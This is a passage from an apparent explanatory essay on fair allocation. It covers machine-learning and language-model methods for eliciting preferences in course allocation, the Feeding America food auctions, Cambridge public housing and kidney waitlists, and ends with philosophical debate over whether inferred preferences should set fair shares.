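| True values | 85 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |
| Form | 75 | 77 | 42 | 45 | 2 and 4 | 110 |
| Model after one answer | 80 | 72 | 42 | 45 | 1 and 4 | 125 |
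| Model after two answers | 80 | 72 | 47 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |

Based on the form alone, she would get courses 2 and 4. She first compares that pair with the model's second choice, 1 and 4. She prefers 1 and 4, so the model raises its value for course 1 and lowers its value for course 2. She then says she prefers 1 and 3 to 1 and 4, which corrects the model's order of courses 3 and 4. Three of the model's four values are still wrong, but it now picks the right schedule.

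The real models are small neural networks that assume an extra course never makes a schedule worse. The computer trains them first on the form and then on the student's answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula, and gives the answers more weight because they should contain fewer mistakes. To choose its questions, it takes the untested schedule that the model rates highest and finds its place in a ranked list of earlier ones. It starts from the middle of the list, so that each answer rules out half of the remaining positions. After 25 answers, the student has ranked at least ten schedules, which settles at least 45 pairwise comparisons.

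Soumalias and colleagues tested the method on simulated students who made mistakes at about the rate that Budish and Kessler had found. The table shows the results for 100 students and 25 courses, with five seats for every four that students wanted. Utilities are percentages of the average utility that Course Match would achieve with everyone's exact preferences.

| Method | Average utility | Utility of worst-off student |
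|---|---|---|
| Students choose schedules in random order | 76.5 | 30.3 |
| Course Match | 79.3 | 41.5 |
| Course Match with 10 questions | 87.6 | 52.2 |
| Course Match with 20 questions | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Course Match with no mistakes on the form | 98.8 | 72.7 |

Replacing a random order with Course Match raises average utility by 2.8 points, and removing every mistake from the form would raise it by another 19.5. Asking ten well-chosen questions recovers about two fifths of those 19.5 points, but asking ten random ones recovers almost nothing, because most concern schedules the student would never get. Across the settings tested, ten well-chosen questions raised average utility by 7–11% and the lowest utility by 17–29%. *Machine Learning-powered Course Allocation*, an earlier version of the paper, reported smaller gains of 4–9% and 10–21%, so the figures depend on details of the method and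 the simulation.

The simulated students answered every question correctly, which real students wouldn't do. At Wharton, 115 students compared their two schedules twice, with the left and right sides swapped, and 17 of them chose a different schedule the second time. That would fit an error rate of about 8% per answer, although some of these students may have liked both schedules equally. The simulation also provides little evidence about preferences that don't fit on the form, because the simulated students could express nearly everything they wanted on it, so correcting their mistakes was enough to bring average utility to 98.8.

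The questions are optional, and a student can go back to the original form even after answering them. In the simulation, a student who answered ten questions when nobody else did got a better schedule 78.5% of the time and a worse one 10.4% of the time. The benefit was about the same if everyone else answered too. Students who skip the questions therefore get no help with their mistakes, and a school would need to check that they aren't mainly the students who found the form hardest.

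Soumalias and colleagues considered fitting one model to all students, which would let it learn from similar students. They decided against it because one student's answers could then change another's estimated preferences, and because students would gain by waiting for others to answer first. The drawback is that each student's model must learn from a single form and a handful of answers.

### Letting a language model answer

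A student might find it easier to write a paragraph than to answer 20 questions. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025), Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues have students describe what they want in their own words, such as classes close together or only one of two similar courses. A language model uses this description to answer about 300 comparison questions on the student's behalf. For each question, the computer draws two versions of the student's preferences that both fit the evidence so far, then asks the model to compare the best schedule under each. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025) proposes similar stand-ins for bidders in auctions.

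In simulations, having a language model answer questions for the student raised the value of the student's schedule by 19.3% compared with using the form alone. Having the student answer twenty questions raised it by 14.2%. Only about 72% of the language model's answers were right, so its advantage came from giving more of them. The training method also gives less weight to answers that conflict strongly with the rest, and without that adjustment the gain was only 8.3%. One student in four still got a worse schedule than they would have with the form alone.

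The method stops working if the language model is much less accurate. When Soumalias and colleagues replaced it with a simulated one that made independent mistakes, the gain was 26.5% at 70% accuracy and 4.3% at 60%. At 55%, students were 14% worse off than with the form alone. The gain was smaller with the real language model at 72% accuracy than with the simulated one at 70%, probably because the real model's mistakes weren't independent. If it misreads a sentence about laboratory sessions, it will get every question about laboratory sessions wrong, and asking more of them only reinforces the mistake in the preference model.

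The main results come from a small language model released in 2024, and newer models should interpret students' descriptions more accurately. In a brief pilot, cut short by cost, a stronger model of that time got over 80% of answers right. But even a better model can't recover preferences that a student leaves out, and the simulation hardly tested for such omissions. A second language model wrote the simulated students' descriptions from a list of their true utilities, including which courses they wanted together and which they wanted to keep apart. Real students would have to notice these preferences themselves and think to mention them.

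The simulation also gave every course unlimited seats, so each student received whatever schedule their preference model rated highest. This is a sensible way to measure how well the models learn, but it doesn't test fair division, because no student's gain could be another's loss. If language models infer preferences more accurately from some students' writing than from others', those students would have an advantage when seats are scarce, and this experiment can't measure how large it would be.

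### Trials with real people

Neither method seems to have had a trial with real students yet. Soumalias and colleagues suggest that a school could test the questions by asking each student, after the allocation, to choose between the schedule they received and the one the form alone would have given them.

The closest test with real people concerns online work. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) asked 781 workers on the survey platform Prolific to describe the tasks they liked and then rank a list of 50. Most rankings were incomplete. Sorting a shuffled list of 50 takes about 39 moves on average, but the workers' final lists were only about 19 moves from their random starting order. People put their favourites at the top and left most of the rest where they were. MBA students did the same when ranking 31 projects that would decide their coursework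 for the semester, so higher stakes didn't solve the problem.

A language model turned each worker's description into utilities by estimating how the worker would weigh each task against a lottery between their favourite and least favourite. Rusak and colleagues then allocated tasks in three ways within artificial markets of 50 people. The first used the model's utilities and gave workers equal budgets to buy chances at each task. The second let workers choose in random order according to their own rankings. In the third, each worker applied for a single task and risked getting nothing.

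Two days later, 704 of the workers came back and chose among the tasks that the three methods had given them, without knowing which method each came from. Workers tended to prefer the result of the single application when few people wanted the same tasks, but leaned towards the results of the other two methods when many did.

This is good evidence that a short description contains useful information about what someone wants. It's weaker evidence that an agency should use the description instead of a ranking, because choosing in turn from people's own unfinished rankings also did well under heavy competition. Someone who gets one of their top 15 choices loses nothing by leaving the other 35 unsorted. The language model method also relied partly on the rankings, since Rusak and colleagues took each worker's favourite task from them. And because the methods differed both in where the preferences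 came from and in how they divided the tasks, we can't tell from the trial which of the two made the difference. Descriptions should help more when new, unranked tasks keep arriving, or when people need combinations of things.

An agency can also use a model to advise people before they report their preferences. Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, tested this in a randomised trial in New York City, where families choose from over 900 high school programmes. Their model predicted admission chances, not preferences, and they used it to send families a list of nearby, high-performing programmes that were very likely to admit their child. Of the 444 applicants who received a list, 16.4% ranked a programme on it. Of the 822 who didn't, 10.5% ranked a programme they would have been recommended. The researchers limited how many applicants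 they pointed to each programme because their simulations showed that recommending every suitable programme to everyone would fill the programmes and make the predictions wrong. No applicant in the trial was rejected by a programme on their list.

With this approach, families still decide what goes on the form and can ignore the advice. But the advice changes their rankings, so an agency that later fitted a preference model to those rankings would partly be learning from its own recommendations.

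## What do preferences estimated from past choices show about food, housing and kidneys?

Researchers have fitted preference models to the choices people made about donated food, public housing and kidneys under the rule in force. They then simulated how the same people would choose under other rules, to predict who would do better. Their comparisons between rules are mostly predictions, although one of the organisations studied changed its rule, and its records from before and after provide a partial check.

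### Feeding America's auctions

Feeding America is a charity that passes donated food to about 200 regional food banks. The economist Canice Prendergast, who helped redesign its allocation system, describes the old and new rules in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017). Until 2005, food banks waited in a queue. A food bank's place depended on how much food it had received compared with its "Goal Factor", a measure of how many poor people lived in its area. Feeding America offered each truckload to the food bank at the front, which had four to six hours to answer. If the food bank refused, the food still counted as received, because donors wanted their warehouses cleared.

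The formula worked as designed, giving a food bank with 1% more need 1.01% more food by weight. But food banks got only about a quarter of their food from Feeding America, which knew little about the rest. The usual complaint was that Feeding America had offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, which already had a warehouse full of them.

Under the new rule, the Choice System, each food bank receives an artificial currency called shares in proportion to its need. Twice a day, food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads, and the highest bidder pays what it bid. At midnight, Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day among all the food banks, again in proportion to need. The auctions were still running in 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

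Many food bank directors distrusted markets, and the designers added several features to protect small food banks:

- They can borrow shares without interest to bid for the most popular loads.
- They can bid jointly and split a truckload.
- They can ask a Feeding America employee to bid for them.
- They can appeal to a committee of food bank directors for extra shares if the formula misses some hardship.

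Any food bank can also bid below zero, earning up to 2,000 shares for taking a load nobody wants. The nightly redistribution of shares helped win the directors over. Prendergast (2015), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, recalls one director realising that if Los Angeles spent a huge number of shares on frozen chicken, the other food banks would receive those shares that night. As of 2017, no food bank had appealed to the committee.

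The old rule treated every pound of food alike, but in the bidding a pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Food banks with few local donors ended up with 66% more of the cheaper food and 10% more of the expensive food than under the old rule, while those with many donors bought less food but of better quality, and left some of their shares unspent. Prendergast (2022), in a later paper also called *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Donations also rose by over 100 million pounds, though it is hard to tell how much of that rise the new rule caused.

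### What the bids reveal

In *Choice by Design*, Altmann uses the bids to estimate what each food bank needed from day to day. The data cover 26,617 auctions between 2014 and 2017 and include the losing bids.

A bid understates what a load is worth, because a winner who bid its full value would gain nothing. Let $\Gamma(b)$ be the chance that a bid of $b$ wins. For a single load worth $v$ shares, the average gain from bidding $b$ is $\Gamma(b)(v-b)$. This is largest where

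$$v = b + \frac{\Gamma(b)}{\Gamma'(b)}.$$

Suppose the chance of winning rises evenly from 0% at a bid of 0 shares to 100% at a bid of 10,000. The fraction then equals $b$, so a food bank that bids 3,000 shares values the load at 6,000. Altmann estimates the real chances from past winning bids and extends the calculation to food banks that bid on several loads at once and think ahead.

The main difficulty is that a food bank's needs depend on what is already in its warehouse, which the data don't show. Altmann infers the stocks from changes in bidding. After a food bank wins a load, its chance of bidding on the same type of food falls by 35%, then recovers as it hands the food out. A quick recovery suggests its clients take that food faster than local donors replace it. Food banks also bid on a smaller share of loads when many similar ones are available, which shows their storage is limited.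 Altmann attributes 93% of the otherwise unexplained variation in bidding to changes in stocks.

Altmann used these estimates to simulate the old queue, the Choice System and several rules in between. The table gives each rule's welfare as the tons of food a day that the Choice System would have to allocate to do as much good. This measure gives more weight to food banks in needier areas.

| Simulated rule | Welfare (tons a day) |
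|---|---|
| Old queue, about ten food banks offered each load | 215 |
| Queue in which every food bank can be offered each load | 232 |
| Auctions of one load at a time | 270 |
| Choice System, with many loads auctioned together | 320 |

The Choice System's advantage over the old queue is 105 tons a day. Altmann reports this as a gain of 32.7%, measured against the 320 tons that Feeding America hands out, but it is about 49% of the old queue's 215 tons. An earlier version of the paper, *Choice, Welfare, and Market Design*, put the gain at 17.1%. One later change was to let food banks adjust what they collect from local donors and give to clients when their stocks are high, which Altmann says increases the estimated benefit of choice. It seems more certain that there is a gain than how large it is, particularly as Prendergast also found one by a different method.

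Across the steps in the table, about 16% of the gain comes from offering each load to every food bank, 36% from letting food banks show how strongly they want a load, and 48% from auctioning loads together. The last two percentages are rough, since the estimated gain from auctioning loads together could be anywhere from 16 to 83 tons. Under the old queue, food banks were about three times as likely to accept any given load, because they didn't know when a better one would come. When they can see the whole day's food, they can leave a load they don't want much to a food bank that needs it more.

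A total like this requires measuring every food bank's gains in the same unit. Altmann measures them in shares, but lets a share be worth up to four times as much to one food bank as to another. Estimating those differences requires assuming that the unexplained part of each food bank's valuations is equally variable. This is much like assuming that everyone has the same choice noise, and could be wrong for the same reasons. Counting how many food banks gain avoids the problem, because it compares each food bank only with itself. On average, 87.9% do better under the Choice System. Those that do worse tend to have less need than average, and seem to have benefited from taking loads that others refused.

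Altmann also simulated sending food to food banks at random, in proportion to need, and letting them refuse it only when they were fuller than they had ever been. The estimated result was worse than giving out no food at all, because unwanted loads cost so much to store and handle.

### Could a central office have done as well?

Feeding America's experience looks like a clear case of Hayek's argument that planners lack the knowledge scattered among individuals, especially knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an empty refrigerator or a lorry with spare room. With prices, nobody has to collect these facts, because people who know their own circumstances can respond to a price without knowing why it changed. A food bank that sees the price of cereal rise will look for something cheaper, even if it has never heard of the factory closure that caused the shortage.

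The estimates show that at about half of the food banks, the daily balance between local donations and food handed out typically varies by more than a truckload. A formula based on local poverty can't follow such changes. Prendergast considered whether Feeding America could have designed a better formula, for example by giving needier food banks less food but of higher quality. With the information it had, Feeding America could have improved somewhat on the old rule, but would not have come close to matching the Choice System.

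Feeding America could have gathered better information. Under the old queue, it learned only whether a food bank accepted a load, and the penalty for refusing distorted even those answers. A central office could now ask for real-time inventory records, learn each food bank's habits, and predict which loads it could use. Altmann was able to reconstruct hidden stocks from bids, which suggests that such predictions could be fairly good. A central office could also consider a whole day's donations together, which might achieve part of the largest gain in the table.

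But Altmann estimated the model from bids, and an office that replaced the auctions with the model would stop receiving new bids. Stock records would help, but a food bank that wanted cereal would have a reason to report empty shelves. A bid is more credible because the food bank gives up shares it could spend on something else. Altmann didn't simulate a central office that allocates food by an estimated model, so we don't know how much of the gap such an office could close. A cautious test would be to use the model to suggest bids that food banks could change.

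The Choice System is also only partly a market in Hayek's sense. Food banks choose which food they want, but Feeding America decides how much each can spend, based on its own estimate of need. Prendergast thinks the system is best seen as a way of combining choice with many small protections for equity, rather than as "a victory for markets per se".

### Waiting for a flat in Cambridge

Public housing is not auctioned, but applicants have to wait for the homes they choose. *Targeting In-Kind Transfers Through Market Design* (Waldinger, 2019) uses the waits they accept to estimate preferences for public housing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with data on 1,726 households that applied for two- or three-bedroom flats between 2010 and 2014.

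Applicants first chose up to three of the city's housing developments. The housing authority later wrote to them with their place in each queue and asked them to pick one development. Households that had made the same first choices received different information about the queues depending on when they applied, so researchers could separate the appeal of a development from the effect of its queue. A 1% longer remaining wait made applicants about 4% less likely to choose a development.

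In the model, being housed in development $j$ after $t$ years is worth

$$e^{-\rho t}\,\frac{v_{ij}-v_{i0}}{\rho}$$

to household $i$, where $v_{ij}$ is its yearly utility there, $v_{i0}$ is its yearly utility if it never gets a flat, and $\rho$ is the rate at which it discounts the future. Waldinger estimates that delaying a flat by a year reduces its value by only about 2.5%. An applicant would therefore wait four more years for a development that improved on their present situation by 11% more.

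Waldinger's model may overstate applicants' patience. It assumes that they expected the waits produced by a long simulation of the system, which averaged up to 6.2 years. In the data, no development had an average wait above 3.75 years for housed applicants. If applicants expected shorter queues than the model assumes, they were less patient than their willingness to join the long ones suggests.

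Half of the applicants would have accepted any development, and 15% would have accepted three at most. This matters because cities differ in how much choice they allow. New York lets applicants wait for a development they like, while Miami offers them the first flat available anywhere and removes them from the list if they refuse. Under a rule like Miami's, people with a tolerable alternative tend to refuse poor matches, which leaves more flats for people with nowhere else to go.

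*Targeting* means directing help to the people who need it most. *Design of Lotteries and Waitlists for Affordable Housing Allocation* (Arnosti and Shi, 2017) shows that when many applicants have little need, an agency must trade off targeting against matching people to homes they like. Which of the two raises total welfare more depends on how people's alternatives are distributed, so a city can't choose a rule from theory alone.

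Waldinger simulated what would happen if Cambridge adopted each of 18 combinations of choice and priority rules that American cities use. The table shows three of them. A tenancy's value is the yearly cash payment that would benefit the household as much as the tenancy does.

| Simulated rule | Tenants' mean income | Tenants in their first-choice development | Average value of a tenancy |
|---|---|---|---|
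| Choice of one development, equal priority | $18,252 | 52% | $15,243 |
| No choice, equal priority | $16,903 | 8% | $10,406 |
| Choice of one development, priority for low incomes | $13,505 | 42% | $15,444 |

Removing choice lowers tenants' mean income by $1,349, but it also reduces the average value of a tenancy by 32%. Giving priority to applicants with incomes below $15,000 lowers the mean income by $4,747 and slightly raises the average value. An agency that wants to house poorer people can therefore do much better by prioritizing applicants by reported income than by removing choice. The simulation assumes that nobody reduces or hides income to gain priority. Waldinger defends this assumption by noting that applicants would have to keep doing so for a long time.

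Choice can even improve targeting. When applicants could choose a neighbourhood but not a development, 50% of tenants would have been at the model's lowest level of consumption without the housing, compared with 47% when applicants had no choice. Desperate applicants could pick the neighbourhood with the shortest queue, and fewer of them dropped off the list before getting an offer.

### Who gains most from money?

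The income a household reports on a form doesn't show everything it can fall back on. Of two families with an income of $10,000, one may be able to stay with relatives while the other has nowhere to go. Waldinger estimates these hidden resources from applicants' behaviour. Those who hold out for a favourite flat probably have better alternatives than those who would accept any flat.

But a family may also be selective because it dislikes public housing. The model allows for tastes for particular developments, but it treats any other difference in how much similar households want public housing as a difference in their hidden resources. Waldinger therefore assumes that, among households with the same recorded characteristics, those that want public housing most would also gain most from an extra dollar, an assumption that can't be confirmed from their choices.

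The assumption affects the verdict through the weight that each household's gain receives. Let $y_i$ be a household's total resources, recorded and hidden. If a flat raises its utility by $g$, the equivalent cash payment is

$$y_i\left(e^{g}-1\right).$$

Suppose two families have the same recorded income, but the model infers that one has $10,000 in total and the other $20,000. If a flat raises each family's utility by 0.5, it is worth about $6,500 to the first and $13,000 to the second. Adding up dollars therefore gives the better-off family's gain twice the weight, even though both families gain the same utility.

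To correct for this, Waldinger uses a standard measure of social welfare with an adjustable aversion to inequality, $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0$, every dollar counts the same. At higher values, a dollar for a household with 1% less counts about $\lambda$% more. In the example, the two families' gains count equally at $\lambda=1$, and the poorer family's gain counts twice as much as the other's at $\lambda=2$. If the selective family is actually just as poor but dislikes the flats on offer, the agency will give its gain too little weight at $\lambda=2$ and too much at $\lambda=0$.

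Waldinger argues that this assumption makes removing choice look as good as it can, because it treats a refusal as the best possible evidence of lower need. Even so, when everyone has equal priority, removing choice is never the best of the simulated rules, however strong the aversion to inequality. If the agency can also favour people with low incomes, removing choice is the best rule only when that aversion is very strong. Waldinger reached the same conclusion in the version of the study published in 2021. The Los Angeles rule, which removes choice and favours people with higher incomes, would be a mistake in Cambridge at any value of $\lambda$. It might do better in Los Angeles, where applicants and housing are different.

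### Accepting or refusing a kidney

Patients on the American waiting list for kidneys from deceased donors also choose between accepting an offer now and waiting for a better one. Fewer than a fifth of the almost 100,000 patients on the list received a transplant in 2018, yet doctors discarded about a fifth of the kidneys they recovered. In *Equilibrium Allocations under Alternative Waitlist Designs* (2019), Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues studied offers to patients in the New York City area from 2010 to 2013. About 1,400 patients joined the list there each year, and doctors there recovered fewer than 200 kidneys. Patients could refuse an offer without losing their place.

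Agarwal and colleagues treat each decision as an *optimal stopping problem*, in which a patient accepts a kidney if it is worth more than continuing to wait. Suppose a patient gets one offer a year, equally likely to be worth 4 or 10, and has an 80% chance of surviving on the list until the next. If the patient holds out for a kidney worth 10, the value of waiting, $W$, satisfies

$$W = 0.8\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\times 10+\tfrac{1}{2}W\right),$$

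so $W$ is about 6.7 and the patient should refuse a kidney worth 4. A sicker patient with a 40% chance of lasting until the next offer should accept it, because waiting is worth only 2.8. The two patients value the kidneys equally and still choose differently. A model that ignored the future would wrongly conclude that the first patient had little use for the kidney.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore combine the acceptance rates with the allocation rule, which determines what each patient could expect from waiting. They find that everyone prefers kidneys from younger donors, but younger patients value them more. Because of differences like this, a better rule can help patients overall without more kidneys.

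A new rule also changes how long patients are willing to wait. Patients can be selective if their priority rises with time on the list, but if newcomers go first, they accept more offers because they can expect worse ones later. In the simulations, putting newcomers first cut discards by 25% but halved patients' welfare, because many accepted poor matches. The simulators that American officials used to compare rules could not have predicted this, because they assumed that patients would accept the same kidneys under any rule.

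The next table compares three other simulated rules with the rule New York used before 2014. It expresses each change in welfare as the increase in donor supply that would have helped patients as much.

| Simulated rule | Welfare, as extra donor supply | Discarded kidneys |
|---|---|---|
| Priority to patients with the highest predicted value from a transplant | 3.5% | 0.2% fewer |
| Offers tailored to patients and donors | 18.2% | over 7% fewer |
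| Tailored offers, with no type of patient much worse off | 12.2% | 4% fewer |

For the New York area, an 18.2% increase would mean at most about 36 extra kidneys a year. The first rule achieves little because it is based on the estimated preferences but not on how patients will respond to their new priority. The actual 2014 reform, which gave the healthiest patients priority for the best kidneys, mainly moved transplants from older to younger patients. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that it barely changed average welfare.

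The rule with the largest average gain harms some types of patient, and protecting those patients reduces the average gain by about a third. The average relies on an interpersonal comparison, as the researchers acknowledge, because it treats the same percentage increase in supply as equally valuable to every patient. They also can't tell whether a patient or a surgeon made each decision, and they assume surgeons act in their patients' interests. If a surgeon refuses a risky kidney to protect a hospital's success rate, the model will treat the refusal as the patient's preference.

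### Do patients' choices save more years of life?

Doctors and officials often judge transplants by survival, but patients' choices may not maximise it. A patient may take a mediocre kidney now to escape dialysis, even if waiting offers a longer life. *Choices and Outcomes in Assignment Mechanisms* (Agarwal, Hodgson and Somaini, 2020) combined a model of patients' decisions with records of how long patients lived to estimate how many years of life each transplant added.

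Under the existing rule, priority and choice together produced transplants that added about 9.3 years of life on average, 1.75 years more than if the kidneys had gone to patients at random. An allocation designed only to maximize the years added could have reached about 14.1 years per transplant. But most of that further gain would have required giving kidneys to relatively healthy patients, who would have lived longer than the others even without a transplant.

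## Should a fair share be measured by inferred preferences at all?

A patient who accepts a mediocre kidney to get off dialysis may know the survival figures and care more about the next two years than about the last two years of life. An official who overrules that patient to add years of life needs a reason beyond the longer survival, because they disagree about what matters.

### The case for preferences

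One argument for using preferences is that people are entitled to judge what is good for them. Another is efficiency. Compared with an equal split, the Nash rule gives Ana 1.67 more without leaving Ben worse off. In the Cambridge simulations, removing choice from the housing list cut the average value of a tenancy by about a third.

The second argument supports using inferred preferences more strongly than the first does. If the agency guesses correctly that Ben wants all of Y and a sixth of X, he receives the same goods as if he had asked for them, and the gain in efficiency is the same. But Ben hasn't decided anything. To respect his judgement, the agency would at least have to show him its guess and let him correct it. An unconscious patient can't correct a guess, so basing it on how they lived may be the closest the agency can get to respecting their judgement.

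### People who have learned to want little

*Adaptive preferences* are preferences that people unconsciously adjust to fit what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster explained them in the 1980s with the fable of the fox that can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and to the position of women. Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which widows complained of poor health far less often than widowers, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region.

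Suppose a council divides 40 hours of home help a week between Rosa and Tom, who have the same disability. It models the utility of $h$ hours as $w\ln h$, where $w$ is how strongly a person wants help, and estimates $w$ from what each of them will give up for an extra hour. The sum rule then gives each person hours in proportion to their $w$. Rosa has had 10 hours a week for years and has stopped planning to go out, while Tom has had 30. If people come to want help in proportion to what they are used to, the estimates will support whichever division the council started with. In this case, the council will estimate $w$ at 1 for Rosa and 3 for Tom, and will give them 10 and 30 hours again. If it had started with 20 hours each, it would have found equal values of $w$ and kept the equal split.

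The Nash rule would give them 20 hours each, because tripling one person's utility doesn't change the allocation it picks. The rule offers less protection when people have adapted their trade-offs to their circumstances. If families from a poor district have learned to prefer the flats that nobody else wants, the Nash rule will tend to give them those flats.

Many people find it paternalistic to override such preferences. If the council tells Rosa that her wants aren't really her own, it claims to know her mind better than she does, and officials have often been wrong when they claimed this about poor people. Nearly everyone's tastes adapt to some extent, and a monk who wants little may have chosen to want little. Elster distinguishes this kind of deliberate change from the fox's, but a record of choices doesn't show which kind led to them.

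The objection has less force when the resource is scarce. A council can give Rosa an equal claim to the 40 hours without forcing help on her. It just doesn't treat her modesty as a reason to give Tom more. It could offer her 20 hours and let her return what she doesn't use, which fits Nussbaum's view that governments should secure opportunities and leave people free to turn them down. If Rosa returned ten hours after a few months, the council could give them to Tom with less risk of being unfair to her. Her keeping them would be weaker evidence that she had always needed them, since people get used to comfort too.

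Sen therefore looks for a standard outside people's preferences. Dagsvik (2012), in *Making Sen's capability approach operational*, explains that Sen judges how well off people are partly by their *capabilities*, the things they have a real opportunity to do or be. By this standard, the council would ask what ten hours of help allow Rosa to do, such as leave the house or see friends. Sen calls a purely subjective view of well-being "ultimately rejectable". A preference model could also easily infer a lack of interest when the data don't show that people are restricted. For example, Dagsvik mentions that in many cities the risk of violence keeps women from sports and social activities. But Dagsvik also points out that Sen doesn't say who should value people's opportunities, and that experts would probably rank them differently.

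Asking people directly doesn't solve this problem. Rosa might well write on a form that ten hours are enough, and the widows near Calcutta were asked too. Inference makes the problem worse when the agency supplements a newcomer's short record with data from similar people. If most of them have learned to expect little, the model will predict that she wants little too, even if she has never lowered her own expectations and would have asked for more on a form.

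### Expensive tastes

People who want a great deal raise the opposite problem. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines Louis, who deliberately acquires a taste for plovers' eggs and old claret. Suppose an agency has £90 to divide between Louis and Mia, who both used to get one unit of satisfaction from each pound. With his new taste, Louis gets only half a unit. To keep them equally satisfied, the agency must now give Louis £60 and Mia £30 instead of £45 each, so his new taste costs Mia £15. The maximin rule produces this division, while the sum rule gives Mia all £90.

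Dworkin concluded in 1981 that egalitarians should equalise resources instead of satisfaction. He imagines shipwrecked people on an island who start with equal numbers of clamshells and bid for everything on it. The auctioneer adjusts the prices and divides the lots until everything sells and nobody wants to run the auction again. Nobody then prefers another person's bundle to their own, since they could have bought it. According to Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24*, Dworkin thinks equality needs a market because the value of a person's share should reflect what other people lose by going without it, and the bids measure that loss. Louis can still buy plovers' eggs, but he has to pay for them from a budget equal to everyone else's.

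This is the equal-budget division that the Nash rule gives Ana and Ben. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, describe the same mechanism with poker chips and read Dworkin as defending it. An agency that imitates the auction still has to know what people would buy, so it may need a preference model. But, as under the Nash rule, it only needs to know each person's trade-offs.

According to a review of *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000), Dworkin wants shares to be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". In his view, people should bear the cost of choosing to consume expensively, but not the cost of being born with a disability. For disabilities, he proposes compensation equal to the insurance people would have bought if they had equal budgets and didn't know their own risk.

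G. A. Cohen and Richard Arneson both objected in 1989 that Dworkin had drawn the line in the wrong place. Cohen thought it should separate choice from bad luck. Louis chose his taste, but someone who has always loved photography and been bored by cheaper hobbies didn't choose to have an expensive one, and Cohen saw no reason why that person should have a worse life for it. Arneson proposed equal *opportunity* for welfare, under which people should start with equally good prospects of satisfying their preferences and then bear the results of their own voluntary choices. Dworkin replied that people usually endorse their tastes and wouldn't want to be rid of them, so they can't reasonably call them a handicap. But he would treat a craving that someone hates like a disability.

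Cohen seems right that some tastes are bad luck, but an agency can rarely find out which ones. Booking logs and forms don't show how somebody came to love photography. An agency that divides a single resource also knows too little about people's lives to equalise their prospects. Dworkin's rule is easier to apply, and if an unchosen want is serious enough, the agency can often treat it as a need.

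Measuring a fair share requires telling needs from tastes. Yaari and Bar-Hillel list them as separate grounds for giving people unequal shares, but a preference model merges them into one number. If an applicant always chooses ground-floor flats, the model assigns these a high utility whether the applicant has a bad heart or just dislikes stairs. On a form, the applicant could give the reason. Inference can also attribute expensive tastes to people who don't have them, as when the maximin rule gave the careless Ben extra X only because he chose less consistently.

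*A Fairness Justification of Utilitarianism* (Piacquadio, 2016) shows how an agency could compare people using only their trade-offs. The agency measures how well off a person is by the smallest set of options that would let them do as well as they do now. Suppose these sets are budgets, with X priced at 1.2 and Y at 0.8. Ana's five sixths of X would cost 1. Ben would also need a budget of 1 to do as well as he does now, so the agency counts them as equally well off. Doubling Ben's utilities doesn't change this, because he would still need the same budget.

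The agency still has to choose the sets. If X cost 1.6 and Y cost 0.4, the same shares would put Ana well ahead of Ben. Piacquadio regards the choice of sets as an ethical one, and warns against leaving such comparisons to data analysts. In one example, two analysts agree completely about how two people trade income against leisure, but one analyst measures income in dollars and the other in thousands of dollars. When they add up the two people's utilities, the first analyst gives one person ten times as much relative weight as the second analyst does, so they recommend different policies. Piacquadio's method prevents the choice of units from affecting the result in this way, but Piacquadio sets aside differences in special needs and household size, which a housing agency can't do.

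### Do choices show what is good for people?

Ben may take Y because he took it last week, because it was at the top of the list, or because nobody told him that X was free. In any of these cases, his choice doesn't show what he wants. If a family's only alternative to a shelter was the street, moving in shows that the shelter was better for them than the street, but almost nothing about how well it suits them.

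Many economists respond by trying to *purify* preferences, which means working out what a person would choose with full information, careful thought and no lapses of self-control. Harsanyi defended one version of this idea, and much of the case for "nudging" people towards better choices relies on another.

Purification can work well for some influences. Suppose an agency lists two flats in random order, and 70% of applicants choose flat A when it comes first, but 45% do when it comes second. In the Bradley–Terry model with $s=1$, these figures correspond to utility differences of 0.85 and −0.20 in favour of A. If being listed first helps both flats equally, averaging these differences removes the order's effect and leaves 0.32, so 58% would choose A if the order had no influence. Nobody is likely to object to this correction, because a flat's place on a list is not a reason to prefer living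 there.

Suppose a family chooses a top-floor flat when an official mentions the view, and a ground-floor flat when the official mentions the stairs. Both are good reasons, so neither conversation distorts the family's preference the way list order does. Averaging the two choices would give a number, but there may be no settled preference for it to measure. In 2016 the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made this objection to purification in general. They argued that it relies on the assumption that each of us has an inner rational agent with complete and stable preferences, and that our psychology prevents this agent from acting on them. Psychologists have found little evidence of such an agent, and a person who reasons perfectly could still be unsure whether to care more about the view or the stairs.

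Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method in 2009. The agency discards choices for which it has independent evidence of a mistake, such as a misread price, and ranks one option above another only if the remaining choices don't conflict. This method gives no ranking for the family with two good reasons, so the official would have to describe both the view and the stairs and ask the family to decide.

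This more modest approach seems right for an agency. The agency can correct specific mistakes that the person would recognise as mistakes, but should be much more reluctant to replace a preference it merely finds unwise. It can't determine what counts as a mistake from the data alone, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a person's behaviour isn't enough to separate their goals from their errors.

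People make mistakes on forms too, as the Wharton students did when their forms contradicted their direct choices. But someone who fills in a form usually knows that it matters. A researcher who booked a slot in five seconds, in a week when half the laboratory was empty, had no reason to think hard about it. If the agency later uses that booking to set the group's share for a year, it treats the booking as a considered choice.

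### Allocating by predicted outcome

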